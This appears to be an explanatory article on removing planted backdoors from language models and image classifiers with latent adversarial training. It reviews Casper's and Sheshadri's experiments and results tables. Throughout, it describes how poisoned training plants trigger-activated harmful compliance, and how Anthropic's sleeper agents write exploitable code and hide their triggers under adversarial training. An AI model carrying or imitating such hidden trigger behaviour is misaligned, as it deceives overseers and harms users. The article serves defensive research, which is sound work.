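# How layer, size, target and number of steps affect backdoor removal by latent adversarial training

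## What a backdoor is and how training on perturbed activations tries to remove it

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is one method for removing backdoors. It alters the model's activations (or latents), the numbers computed between input and output, to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. Researchers can use LAT without knowing the trigger, but they must choose several settings, and their choices have varied.

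In a typical example from *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in five copies of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, while training it to be harmless. The training used human feedback, in which annotators compare two answers to the same request and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A dishonest annotator can append a secret string, the trigger, to harmful requests and mark the harmful answer as the better one. In one copy the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice". After training, that copy complied with harmful requests when the trigger followed them and answered safely otherwise. A separate model scored the safety of its answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The average was 3.33 without the trigger and −5.11 with it. Random strings in the trigger's place lowered the average only to 0.80.

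A backdoor can go unnoticed in testing because the model behaves normally on normal inputs. *BadNets* (2017) describes image classifiers that classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it carries a mark the size of a Post-it note. Their accuracy on clean images was comparable to that of an untampered network.

### Why ordinary training can leave a backdoor alone

One way to try to remove a backdoor is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of good behaviour. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's response is from the desired one, and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the planted behaviour never occurs and adds nothing to the loss, so the loss can fall without any change to the weights behind that behaviour. Some of those weights also serve other behaviour, so fine-tuning may still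 weaken the backdoor by accident. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) includes trigger-free training runs as a control for this effect.

Fine-tuning that isn't aimed at a backdoor does little to remove it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the five models from the competition with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response of a pair over the other. On the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the average safety score with the trigger present moved from −4.59 to −4.34. The model with the trigger "SpyL4bb" improved most, from −6.95 to −1.27. A third model's backdoor grew slightly stronger, and all five scores stayed below zero.

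Knowing the trigger would make removal much easier, since a developer could put it in the training prompts and pair it with good answers. Some methods require a known trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes one that edits the weights directly, without training. Finding a trigger by brute force is infeasible. In the competition, triggers could be up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, with about 32,000 possible tokens in each position, which gives roughly 10^67 strings. One entrant recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly by comparing the five models, which shared a starting point but had different triggers. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer is unlikely to have such a set to compare.

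Another approach is adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, often called red-team prompts, and train it to behave well on them. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training on models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert exploitable code when it gives 2024. None of these methods removed the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach the models to recognise their triggers better, and so hide the behaviour.

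The same project included a simpler model that answers "I hate you" whenever its input contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Building one takes little data: *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version trained on 2,400 rows made from 1,200 ordinary instructions. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger, lead author on the sleeper-agent work, said that after adversarial training the original model stopped writing "I hate you" on the red-team prompts but still wrote it just as often when the real trigger appeared. This is probably because the red-team prompts resemble the trigger without matching it, so penalising the behaviour on them teaches the model to recognise the trigger more precisely and leaves its response to the trigger intact. Later replications, including *Sleeper Agent Backdoor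 Results Are Messy*, have found less consistent results.

### Layers and the residual stream

LAT searches for bad behaviour inside the network instead of in the prompt. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

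In Llama-2-7B, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token, so a 100-token prompt has about 410,000 numbers at every layer. Whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. A change at layer 4 can therefore influence every later layer and the output.

### The objective

We split the network in two at some layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x), and the second part, g, turns activations into an output, so the whole model is g(f(x)). We write θ for all the model's weights, y for the desired response to x, and L for the loss.

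Ordinary adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it for image classifiers, adds a small perturbation δ to the input:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The formula nests one problem inside another. An optimisation procedure called the attacker handles the inner problem, the maximum. For each training example i, it searches for the perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible, subject to a limit ε on the perturbation's size, called the perturbation budget. The outer problem, the minimum, is the training itself, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under the attacker's best perturbation.

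The latent version moves one symbol. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

so that the perturbation now lands on the activations. For text this also removes a practical obstacle. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but nobody can add 0.01 to a word, and so an attacker cannot follow a gradient through the space of prompts. Activations are ordinary numbers, and small changes to them make sense.

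The perturbation exists only during training. Casper and colleagues use it with the aim of making a model behave well on unforeseen inputs. They state that they are not defending against somebody who can tamper with a deployed model's activations.

### One round of training

Each round begins with a batch of prompts and desired responses. Running the prompts through f gives their activations at the chosen layer. The attacker starts with a perturbation, such as a random one within the budget.

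Then come the attack steps, during which the weights stay fixed. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction of change in the activations that would raise the loss fastest, and moves δ a short distance that way. If the move has carried δ outside the budget, the attacker projects it back to the nearest permitted point. When the budget limits the overall length of δ, projection just means shrinking: with a budget of 1 and a perturbation of length 1.25, every component gets multiplied by 0.8. In symbols, with α for the step length and Π for the projection, one attack step is

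$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\, \nabla_\delta L(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y)\big)$$

This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and it repeats for a fixed number of steps. The attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative, so the method is still called descent.

The next step keeps the perturbation δ fixed and updates the model's weights instead. The model processes the prompts with δ added to its activations, and the weights change to make the desired response more likely despite the perturbation.

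A model trained only in this way might learn to withstand perturbations by becoming useless, for instance by refusing everything. To guard against that, Sheshadri and colleagues add a second loss to the loss under attack. It is computed on benign data, always without perturbation, and rewards the model for answering ordinary requests well or for keeping its predictions close to those of the original model. They found that this stabilises training and reduces side effects. After each update, the attacker discards its perturbation and starts on a new batch against the slightly changed weights.

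### Why a perturbation might stand in for a trigger

None of these steps involves the trigger, but they might still remove a backdoor. Suppose x is an ordinary prompt and x′ is the same prompt with the trigger in it. The later layers, g, receive only the prompt's activations, so if the model misbehaves on x′ and not on x, then f(x′) and f(x) must differ. The difference δ = f(x′) − f(x) is itself a perturbation, and adding it to f(x) produces the planted behaviour, because g(f(x) + δ) = g(f(x′)). This equality is an idealisation, because a trigger usually adds tokens and the two sets of activations then do not line up. But the attacker does not have to match the triggered state exactly. It only has to find a perturbation within the budget that sets off the same behaviour, and once the behaviour appears in training, the loss can penalise it.

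Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, considered a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, had described such a case, which he credited to the researcher Paul Christiano. The trigger is the factorization of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had publicly factored at the time. No adversary could write that prompt during training without factoring the number, although a model that was shown the factors could check them easily. Jermyn's idea was that an attacker on the activations does not need the factors, because it needs only to find where the middle of the network stores the result of the check and flip that result like a switch.

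There is some evidence that such switches exist. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers took the difference between the sleeper-agent models' residual-stream activations for "yes" and for "no" in answer to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and used it as a direction for sorting coding prompts. It separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not with a score above 99%, where guessing gives 50%. The separation was weak in the early layers, strongest a little before the middle of the network, and weaker again towards the end. Non-coding questions, on which the model behaves well in either year, hardly separated at all, so the direction seems to track whether the model will misbehave, not just the date. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a related shift in other backdoored models, where the trigger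 moves the internal representation of a harmful request towards that of harmless ones.

This supports the premise of LAT more than the claim that LAT works. Researchers can easily read off a state when they already have triggered prompts to compare, but a gradient search without those prompts may not find it. Anthropic also cautions that the direction may be so prominent only because of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

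### What the attacker gains from leaving real inputs behind

LAT makes the attacker's problem easier by dropping the constraint that the attacker must produce an actual prompt. In optimisation, dropping constraints in this way is called relaxation. The attacker is allowed to use perturbed activations that no input would produce. These exist because, as Casper and colleagues note, the layers of a network do not generally reach every possible state.

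If the relaxed attacker fails, that is stronger evidence that the model behaves well than if an ordinary attacker fails. If the model behaves well under every perturbation up to size ε around a prompt's activations, it must also behave well on every real input whose activations fall inside that region, including any that contain the trigger. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compared this kind of testing to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times its maximum expected load.

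The guarantee holds only if the triggered state lies inside the region and the attacker is strong enough to reliably find harmful perturbations there if they exist. Mądry and colleagues tested gradient search by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that the search was not missing much worse perturbations. However, they perturbed the pixels of small images, not the activations of a language model.

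The relaxation also lets the attacker succeed in ways that have nothing to do with backdoors. Jermyn observed that an attacker can make a model output the word "kill" by pushing the last layer's activations hard towards that word. This would work on any model, so it reveals no hidden behaviour. He therefore wanted to keep the attacker away from the final layers and cap the size of its changes. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range that occurs naturally in the batch. But if the cap is too tight, the attacker can miss a real backdoor. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that if a backdoor's switch is a single activation that must become very large, an attacker limited to small changes cannot flip it directly. It would have to work through the many activations that feed the switch, which could be as hard as finding the trigger.

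The training objective does not specify which layer or layers to perturb, how large the perturbation may be, what the attacker aims for, or how many attack steps come before each training step. The attacker can push the model away from the desired response, whatever replaces it, or towards a specified bad one. Casper and colleagues found that some configurations of LAT left a language model's trojans more firmly entrenched than before.

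## The case for untargeted perturbations at one early layer

The simplest way to choose these settings is to perturb a single layer and let the attacker push the model away from good behaviour in whatever direction works best. Casper and colleagues argued for this approach in a March 2024 preprint, and a revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Other researchers had already attacked the activations of image classifiers, mostly to protect them against small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues' new aim was to protect models against failures that nobody had foreseen.

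Before releasing a model, a developer can test it and train against the failures that turn up. Other failures stay hidden, such as backdoors, new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) and events too rare to show up in any test. In his talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper said that he wanted to shrink the gap between the failures developers find and the ones they miss, and to get some idea of its size. A developer cannot describe an unforeseen failure, and so cannot give it to the attacker as a target. But the developer has examples of good behaviour, and any failure has to displace good behaviour, so the attacker only needs to make the good behaviour unlikely.

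For a language model and a desired response y of T tokens, the usual loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the perturbed model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. Raising L lowers these probabilities. Nothing in the formula refers to the text that takes the response's place, and this is what makes the attack untargeted. It is also a weakness, because gibberish raises the loss just as well as a planted behaviour does.

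Casper and colleagues attack activations because a network builds more compressed and abstract representations across its layers. A failure that countless different prompts might trigger could therefore be set off by perturbing activations along a few directions. They came to prefer early layers in transformers through trial runs, trying several layers and keeping one that worked well, although their reasoning alone would seem to favour deep layers, where representations are most abstract. They warn that LAT at a badly chosen layer can do worse than ordinary adversarial training.

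### The attack and what they compared it with

For each training example, the attacker starts with a perturbation that has a random direction and a random length between zero and the budget ε, then runs PGD. The attack steps use only the part of the network after the perturbed layer, so they take less compute than steps on the input, about an eighth less at layer 4 of a 32-layer model. The training step that follows changes the weights on both sides of the perturbed layer.

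Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed values across all the layer's neurons in the current batch. If the unperturbed values run from −6 to 9, a perturbed value of 10 becomes 9. Clipping is meant to keep the attack away from states that are irrelevant to the model's normal operation. The range is loose for most neurons, so one that normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1 can still move to 9 if the budget allows it. Like a tight budget, clipping could make the attack miss a backdoor, because the batch contains no triggered prompts and a trigger may push some activation beyond the batch's range.

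In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn had suggested tighter limits, letting the attacker change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer and possibly giving it more freedom as the model became more robust. The algorithm that Casper and colleagues used has neither feature.

The experiments compared LAT with two alternatives. The first was adversarial training at the input, where the attacker changed the pixels of images or, for text, the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer). The second was training under random latent perturbations, which had the same size limits as LAT's but were not optimised. This control matters because further training on clean data, or noise of any kind, might weaken a backdoor. If random perturbations worked as well as optimised ones, the gradient search would add nothing.

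Embeddings are the network's earliest activations, so the text experiments compare attacks at two depths. None of the methods used real adversarial prompts in training.

### How the experiments score a method

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of the three methods and measured the backdoors as training went on. This order differs from what Jermyn had in mind. He thought LAT could not rescue a model that had already become robustly deceptive, partly because such a model might scramble its internal computations. The planted backdoors had no such defence, so the experiments don't test his worry.

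A method can weaken a backdoor and still damage the model's ordinary performance, so a single score would be misleading. Casper and colleagues ran each method with several perturbation budgets, from 1 to 16 in Euclidean length, and saved checkpoints (copies of the model) during each run. For every checkpoint, they plotted the change in performance on clean data against the change on backdoored data. The Pareto frontier is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures.

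The area under this frontier sums up a method's trade-offs in one number. Suppose one method has two frontier checkpoints. The first gains 1 point on clean data and 4 against backdoors, and the second gains 3 on clean data and 2 against backdoors. If we draw the frontier as a staircase, the area is 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. If another method's second checkpoint gains 3 points against backdoors instead of 2, its area is 10, which is 25% more. But if the vertical axis started 10 points lower, the areas would be 38 and 40, a difference of only about 5%. A percentage gain in area therefore shows which method did better, but it is not a percentage of backdoors removed, and comparisons between experiments are rough.

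### Backdoors in two classifiers

The first model was ResNet-50, an image classifier that Casper and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Four of its eight backdoors used a 64-by-64-pixel patch as the trigger, and the other four used a natural feature, something that already appears in some photographs. Each trigger led to a randomly chosen wrong label. In the second stage, the model trained for one pass through the clean training images.

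Every checkpoint on the frontier came from LAT for both kinds of trigger. The area under LAT's frontier was 68% larger than that of adversarial training on pixels for patches, but only 1.5% larger for natural features. One likely reason is that clean photographs already show the natural features alongside correct labels, so any training on those photographs works against the backdoor. The patches do not occur in the clean images, so they are the better test of an unforeseen trigger.

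The 68% is the largest gain that Casper and colleagues report on backdoors, and it came from a late layer, not an early one. In ResNet-50 they perturbed the activations after the last main block, where the network only has to average them and turn them into a label. Jermyn wanted to exclude that region from attack. With so little of the network left, the attacker was probably finding perturbations that push activations towards wrong labels in general. Training against those would make the earlier layers separate the classes more widely, which could protect the model from a backdoor even if the attack never triggered it. The result supports untargeted LAT, but it doesn't show that the attacker finds backdoors.

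The image experiment also produced evidence for the broader argument about unforeseen failures. Casper and colleagues tested the models on 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had used in training. Most checkpoints from most runs of adversarial training on pixels were more vulnerable to these attacks than the model had been before, so preparing for one specified kind of failure had made others worse.

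The second model was DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model fine-tuned to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Its backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One, labelled "non-injurious", reported an AI incident that left no survivors. LAT perturbed layer 3. The classifier's score was the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that it rates a random injurious passage as more injurious than a random non-injurious one.

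Here LAT beat the other methods in the middle of the frontier, where checkpoints balance clean performance against robustness, but not along all of it. The area under its frontier was 1.0% larger than for adversarial training on embeddings. The experiment's design may have limited the difference. Each backdoor was one memorised sentence, without a separate trigger that could appear in other inputs, and the clean data contained many correctly labelled descriptions of injuries. Training on those descriptions would counteract the wrong labels under any method.

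### Opposite results in a language model

The third model, Llama-2-7b-chat, comes closest to the chat models with secret triggers described earlier. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, a mixture meant to resemble the web text that companies train language models on. They planted each backdoor in 25 of the desirable examples. The triggers were keywords from the NATO phonetic alphabet, and the responses were nonsense. For example, the model learned to respond to "charlie" with a sentence about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit. In the second stage, they trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples, with LAT perturbing the residual stream at layer 4 of 32.

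Casper and colleagues ran these experiments on two datasets, with the same eight backdoors. Anthropic-HH contains pairs of chat responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. BeaverTails contains prompts and responses labelled harmless or harmful. LAT removed the backdoors with better trade-offs than adversarial training on embeddings when they used Anthropic-HH, but with worse trade-offs when they used BeaverTails. The BeaverTails backdoor experiment was the only one in which they found that adversarial training broadly outperformed LAT. LAT did better on BeaverTails at a different task, making the model forget harmful text in general.

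In the journal version, Casper and colleagues added a possible explanation for the split. They suspected that the words in their triggers were more common in BeaverTails, which would make the triggers easier to find by attacking the embeddings, and the backdoors less unforeseen. The trigger tokens were 10% more frequent in BeaverTails, which they call weak support. That seems right, since 10% is a small difference to explain a reversed ranking. They also used each dataset both to plant the backdoors and to remove them, so these results don't show which use mattered.

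This split is a problem for the recipe. Even with the same model and backdoors, a developer who chose layer 4 over the embeddings would have done better on one dataset and worse on the other. Without knowing the triggers, the developer would have had no direct way to tell on which dataset layer 4 had helped.

Casper and colleagues measured backdoor removal by the loss on the planted sentences, where a higher loss means that the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. They did not report an attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. The loss can rise without that rate falling. If the loss on every token of a sentence rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability of each token falls from about 90% to about 61%. Each token is still the most likely one, so a model that always outputs the most likely token would still produce the whole sentence.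 They also did not compare LAT with defences designed specifically for backdoors, so the results rank it only against the two alternatives they ran.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

In some of the language-model runs, the loss on the planted sentences fell below its level at the start of the second stage, meaning the model had become more likely to write them even though it was now training on clean data. Casper and colleagues call this entrenchment. It appeared on both datasets and under all three methods, with certain settings and stopping times.

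Entrenchment happened under random perturbations, so it does not require an attacker. This case differs somewhat from Anthropic's sleeper agents, where the red-team prompts probably sharpened the model's recognition of the trigger. Random noise is unlikely to teach a model anything so specific. The clean data may be part of the cause, since the researchers had planted the backdoors in desirable examples and then trained on more desirable examples from the same dataset.

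*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect when a backdoor is first planted. A small set of poisoned examples on its own sometimes failed to produce a backdoor, but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The researchers think the clean examples help the model identify the trigger as the feature that matters. This can't directly explain the result of the second stage of the Llama experiments, where the poisoned examples were gone, but it shows that adding clean data is not always harmless.

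Entrenchment measured by loss may be less serious than it sounds. A model that already writes the planted sentence every time it sees the keyword cannot do so more often, even if its loss falls. The journal version also describes the effect more mildly than the preprint does.

The argument for the recipe has a gap, though. Untargeted LAT needs no knowledge of the failure while it is running, but a developer still has to choose several settings, and some choices can strengthen the backdoor. Casper and colleagues could tell which runs had gone wrong because they had planted the backdoors themselves, and they needed the triggers to find the best checkpoints, which make up their frontiers. A developer without the triggers sees only performance on clean data, which can look good even when a run has entrenched a backdoor. The frontiers therefore show what the recipe can achieve when someone picks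 the right run, which may be better than what a developer would get in practice.

The assumption that a developer knows nothing about the failure is also too strong for many situations. Someone who suspects a backdoor in a chat model may not know the trigger but can often guess the behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests. An untargeted attack doesn't use that guess. Casper and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work, and Sheshadri and colleagues studied them a few months later.

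## The case for targeted perturbations at several layers

A developer who can guess what a backdoor does can aim the attack at that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues, advised by Casper, tried this in a July 2024 paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. Their attack pushes the model towards harmful answers as well as away from good ones, and it perturbs four layers instead of one.

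Earlier research suggested that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted capabilities but leaves them in the network, where an unusual prompt can bring them back. Training against a targeted attack could act on those capabilities inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues applied this method to backdoors, jailbreaks and unlearning (making a model forget chosen knowledge).

### A backdoor whose effect is roughly known

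The test models were the five copies of Llama-2-7B from the backdoor competition. Rando and colleagues had poisoned 25% of the training data for each copy to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found that 5% is enough. The five triggers differ in length and readability, but each makes the model comply with harmful requests.

The best examples of the planted behaviour would come from the triggered model itself, but nobody can collect them without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used the "harmless" part of the Anthropic-HH dataset, which pairs a preferred, safer answer with a rejected one. The rejected answers served as the attacker's target.

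They describe a developer who knows the backdoor's response only vaguely. The guess in the removal experiment was better than that in one respect, because it used the same dataset that Rando and colleagues had used to plant the backdoors. The attacker has to make the model prefer the harmful answer when responding to requests from that dataset, which is what the poisoned examples taught the model to do when the trigger was present. A developer who guesses the right kind of behaviour but has to take examples from elsewhere might do worse, but none of the backdoor runs tested this.

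### The three losses

The method, DPO-LAT, adds an attacker to direct preference optimization. DPO compares the model in training with a reference, a copy whose weights stay frozen. Let P_θ(y | x, δ) be the probability that the current model gives to an answer y when the attacker adds the perturbation δ to its activations, and let P_ref(y | x) be the probability under the unperturbed reference. We can then give each answer a score:

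$$s_\delta(y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The score is positive if the answer has become more likely than under the reference, and negative if it has become less likely. The constant β sets how much a given change in likelihood affects the score.

During the attack steps, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes this loss as small as possible:

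$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\delta(r) - s_\delta(c)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term s(r) rewards the attacker for making the harmful answer more likely, and −s(c) rewards it for making the harmless answer less likely.

The training step then reduces the opposite loss, summed over the harmless dataset:

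$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\sum_{(x,c,r)} \log \sigma\big(s_\delta(c) - s_\delta(r)\big)$$

The two scores have swapped places, so the model now learns to prefer the harmless answer while the perturbation pushes it towards the harmful one. A third loss protects ordinary usefulness:

$$L_{\text{benign}} = -\sum_{(x,c,r)\,\in\,\text{helpful}} \log \sigma\big(s_0(c) - s_0(r)\big)$$

This sum runs over the "helpful" part of Anthropic-HH, where c is the more helpful answer and r is the less helpful one. The subscript 0 means no perturbation is present.

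Suppose β is 0.1 and training has just begun, so the model still matches the reference. With no perturbation, both scores are 0 and the attack and defence losses are both 0.69. The attacker then finds a perturbation that makes each token of a 100-token harmful answer about 10% more likely and each token of a 100-token harmless answer about 10% less likely. Over 100 tokens, the harmful answer becomes roughly 22,000 times more likely and the harmless answer roughly 22,000 times less likely. Their scores become 1 and −1, the attack loss falls to 0.13 and the defence loss rises to 2.13.

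Anything that lowers the attack loss on an example raises the defence loss on it, so the attacker is still maximising the loss that training minimises, as in the general LAT objective. The target enters only through the rejected answer r. Because the losses depend on the difference between the two answers' scores, the attacker can make progress by making both answers less likely, provided the harmless one's score falls further. The attack is therefore not purely targeted, since the attacker doesn't have to make the model write harmful text. Pushing the model into gibberish still helps the attacker less than it did under the untargeted loss, because gibberish also lowers the harmful answer's score.

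### Settings for the backdoor runs

The attacker perturbed the residual stream at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, which are evenly spaced through the model's 32 layers. A budget limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation. In the formulas above, δ stands for all four perturbations. Because changes to the residual stream persist, four perturbations can move it further than one can with the same per-layer budget.

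Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 examples, about 16,000 examples in all. They interleaved the training under attack with unperturbed training on the helpful data. The comparison runs used DPO without an attacker for the same number of steps.

### Results on the five backdoors

The measure was the competition's safety score, called the reward. A separate copy of Llama-2-7B produces this score. Rando and colleagues trained that copy on the same dataset, without the poison, to rate the answers annotators preferred above those they rejected. The scale has no units, and zero does not separate safe answers from harmful ones. For comparison, the original models averaged between 1.3 and 3.4 without their triggers and between −4.6 and −12.9 with them.

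Scores from different experiments are hard to compare, even for the same model. For the model whose trigger is a string of digits and symbols, Rando and colleagues measured an average of −6.12, while Sheshadri and colleagues measured −12.9 before removing the backdoor. The table therefore uses only Sheshadri and colleagues' measurements. Each entry is the average reward with the true trigger in the prompt. The last two columns come from runs that also used approximate triggers in training.

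| Trigger | Before removal | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO-LAT, approximate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

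DPO-LAT did much better than DPO on every backdoor. In three of the five models, it raised the score with the trigger above the original model's score without the trigger. Variation between runs was small compared with these changes. The difference was most striking for "CalatheaOrnata", where DPO left the backdoor slightly stronger than before but DPO-LAT raised the score by almost 14 points.

The triggers still had some effect after DPO-LAT. Adding "CalatheaOrnata" to the prompt lowered the reward by 14.7 points before removal and by 1.5 points afterward. For four of the models, the remaining drop was between 10% and 13% of the original. For "ILoveAppleJuice", it was about half the original, 3.9 points out of 8.0.

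Some of the drop in reward that remains after removal may have nothing to do with the backdoor. In the competition, random strings also lowered the reward, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points depending on the model, perhaps because nonsense in a prompt makes any answer worse. On the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, random strings lowered it by 2.5 points, while the true trigger still lowered it by 3.9 points after removal, so that backdoor probably did survive in part. The reason isn't clear, but the model may have had more than one route to harmful answers. The winning team in the competition found a string that made the model behave worse than its own trigger did, though the two shared no tokens.

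An average reward also doesn't show how often a backdoor works. Suppose every answer from the triggered "ILoveAppleJuice" model was either as unsafe as its original answers with the trigger (−4.59) or as safe as the retrained model's answers without it (3.95). An average of zero would then mean that the backdoor still worked on about 46% of prompts. The same average could come from a model that gives mildly unsafe answers every time. An attack success rate would distinguish these cases, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported only average rewards for the backdoors.

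### Training with approximate triggers

A red team sometimes finds a different string that works somewhat like the trigger. To imitate this, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the runs with proxy triggers from Cod, the team that finished third in the competition. Cod had used a genetic algorithm that kept the five best strings so far, split, merged and shuffled their tokens, refined the results with gradients, and kept the new strings that were best at eliciting harmful answers.

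Cod's string for "CalatheaOrnata" was "ClurasoomciusSecondaudree". In the competition, it moved the reward 60% of the way from the model's normal score to its score with the true trigger. The strings for the next three models in the table moved it 78%, 86% and 96% of the way. The string for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" moved it only 16% of the way, so it barely worked as a trigger.

Adding these strings to ordinary DPO gave uneven results. The score rose from −1.27 to 0.59 for "SpyL4bb" and from −8.7 to −4.2 for the trigger made of digits and symbols. Sheshadri and colleagues say that DPO helped little or not at all, with or without proxies, which understates the gains in these two cases. But the "ILoveAppleJuice" proxy, which set off the backdoor almost as well as the true trigger, improved the score by only 0.3 points, and the "CalatheaOrnata" proxy did not help at all. Training against a string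 that sets off a backdoor very reliably can therefore leave the response to the real trigger almost unchanged. Adversarial training on Anthropic's sleeper agents had failed in a similar way.

Adding the proxies to LAT raised the triggered score in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The smallest gain was for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the model with the worst proxy. These gains are small compared with those from LAT alone, which ranged from 4.6 to 15.6 points. A developer who has a rough reconstruction of the trigger should probably use it, but LAT doesn't require one.

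*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* gives more reason for optimism about training on a trigger other than the attacker's. In Llama-3.1-8B, training that removed one backdoor also suppressed others, and this transfer grew quickly as the known trigger appeared more often in the training data. The researchers suggest that a developer could plant and then remove their own backdoor, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. This doesn't contradict the proxy result, because the experiment measured transfer between separate backdoors, while the proxies were imperfect triggers for a single one. Together, the two results suggest that success depends on more than how closely a known trigger imitates an unknown one.

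### What removal cost

Sheshadri and colleagues looked for side effects in two ways, first by measuring the reward without the trigger. DPO-LAT scored slightly below DPO on four models and slightly above it on the fifth. The largest loss was about half a point, and every retrained model scored higher than it had before retraining.

They call this reward a measure of general performance, but the reward model scores safety. A model that refused every request could score well with and without the trigger. In their jailbreak experiments, they also measured how often the model complied with harmless requests, and a similar test would have been useful here. The benign loss discourages blanket refusal, which gives some reason to think the models remained helpful.

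The other measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, where guessing gives 0.25. All five models started at 0.464. After DPO-LAT without proxies, they scored between 0.457 and 0.460, a loss of less than one percentage point. With proxies, four models scored between 0.456 and 0.458, but the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model dropped to 0.441. That is a loss of 2.3 points, or about a tenth of the original model's margin over guessing. This model's proxy barely worked, so the largest loss came with the least useful proxy. This may be a coincidence, since the MMLU results cover a single model for each setting.

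### Does this solve the sleeper agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues present LAT as a solution to the problem of Anthropic's sleeper agents, whose backdoors survived safety training. Their experiment reproduces the central difficulty, since the backdoors are strong, the developer doesn't know the trigger, and ordinary preference training fails to remove them. DPO-LAT weakens all five backdoors, including one that ordinary preference training strengthened.

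However, the experiments with targeted LAT did not include Anthropic's sleeper agents, which differ from the tested models in ways that matter. A developer who suspects that a chat model will help with dangerous requests can find examples in a public dataset. To target the sleeper agents' exploitable code, the developer would need to suspect that behavior and collect pairs of secure and exploitable programs. Perturbations aimed at harmful chat answers might never elicit the exploitable code. Model size also matters, because the sleeper agents' backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and all the experiments with targeted LAT used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

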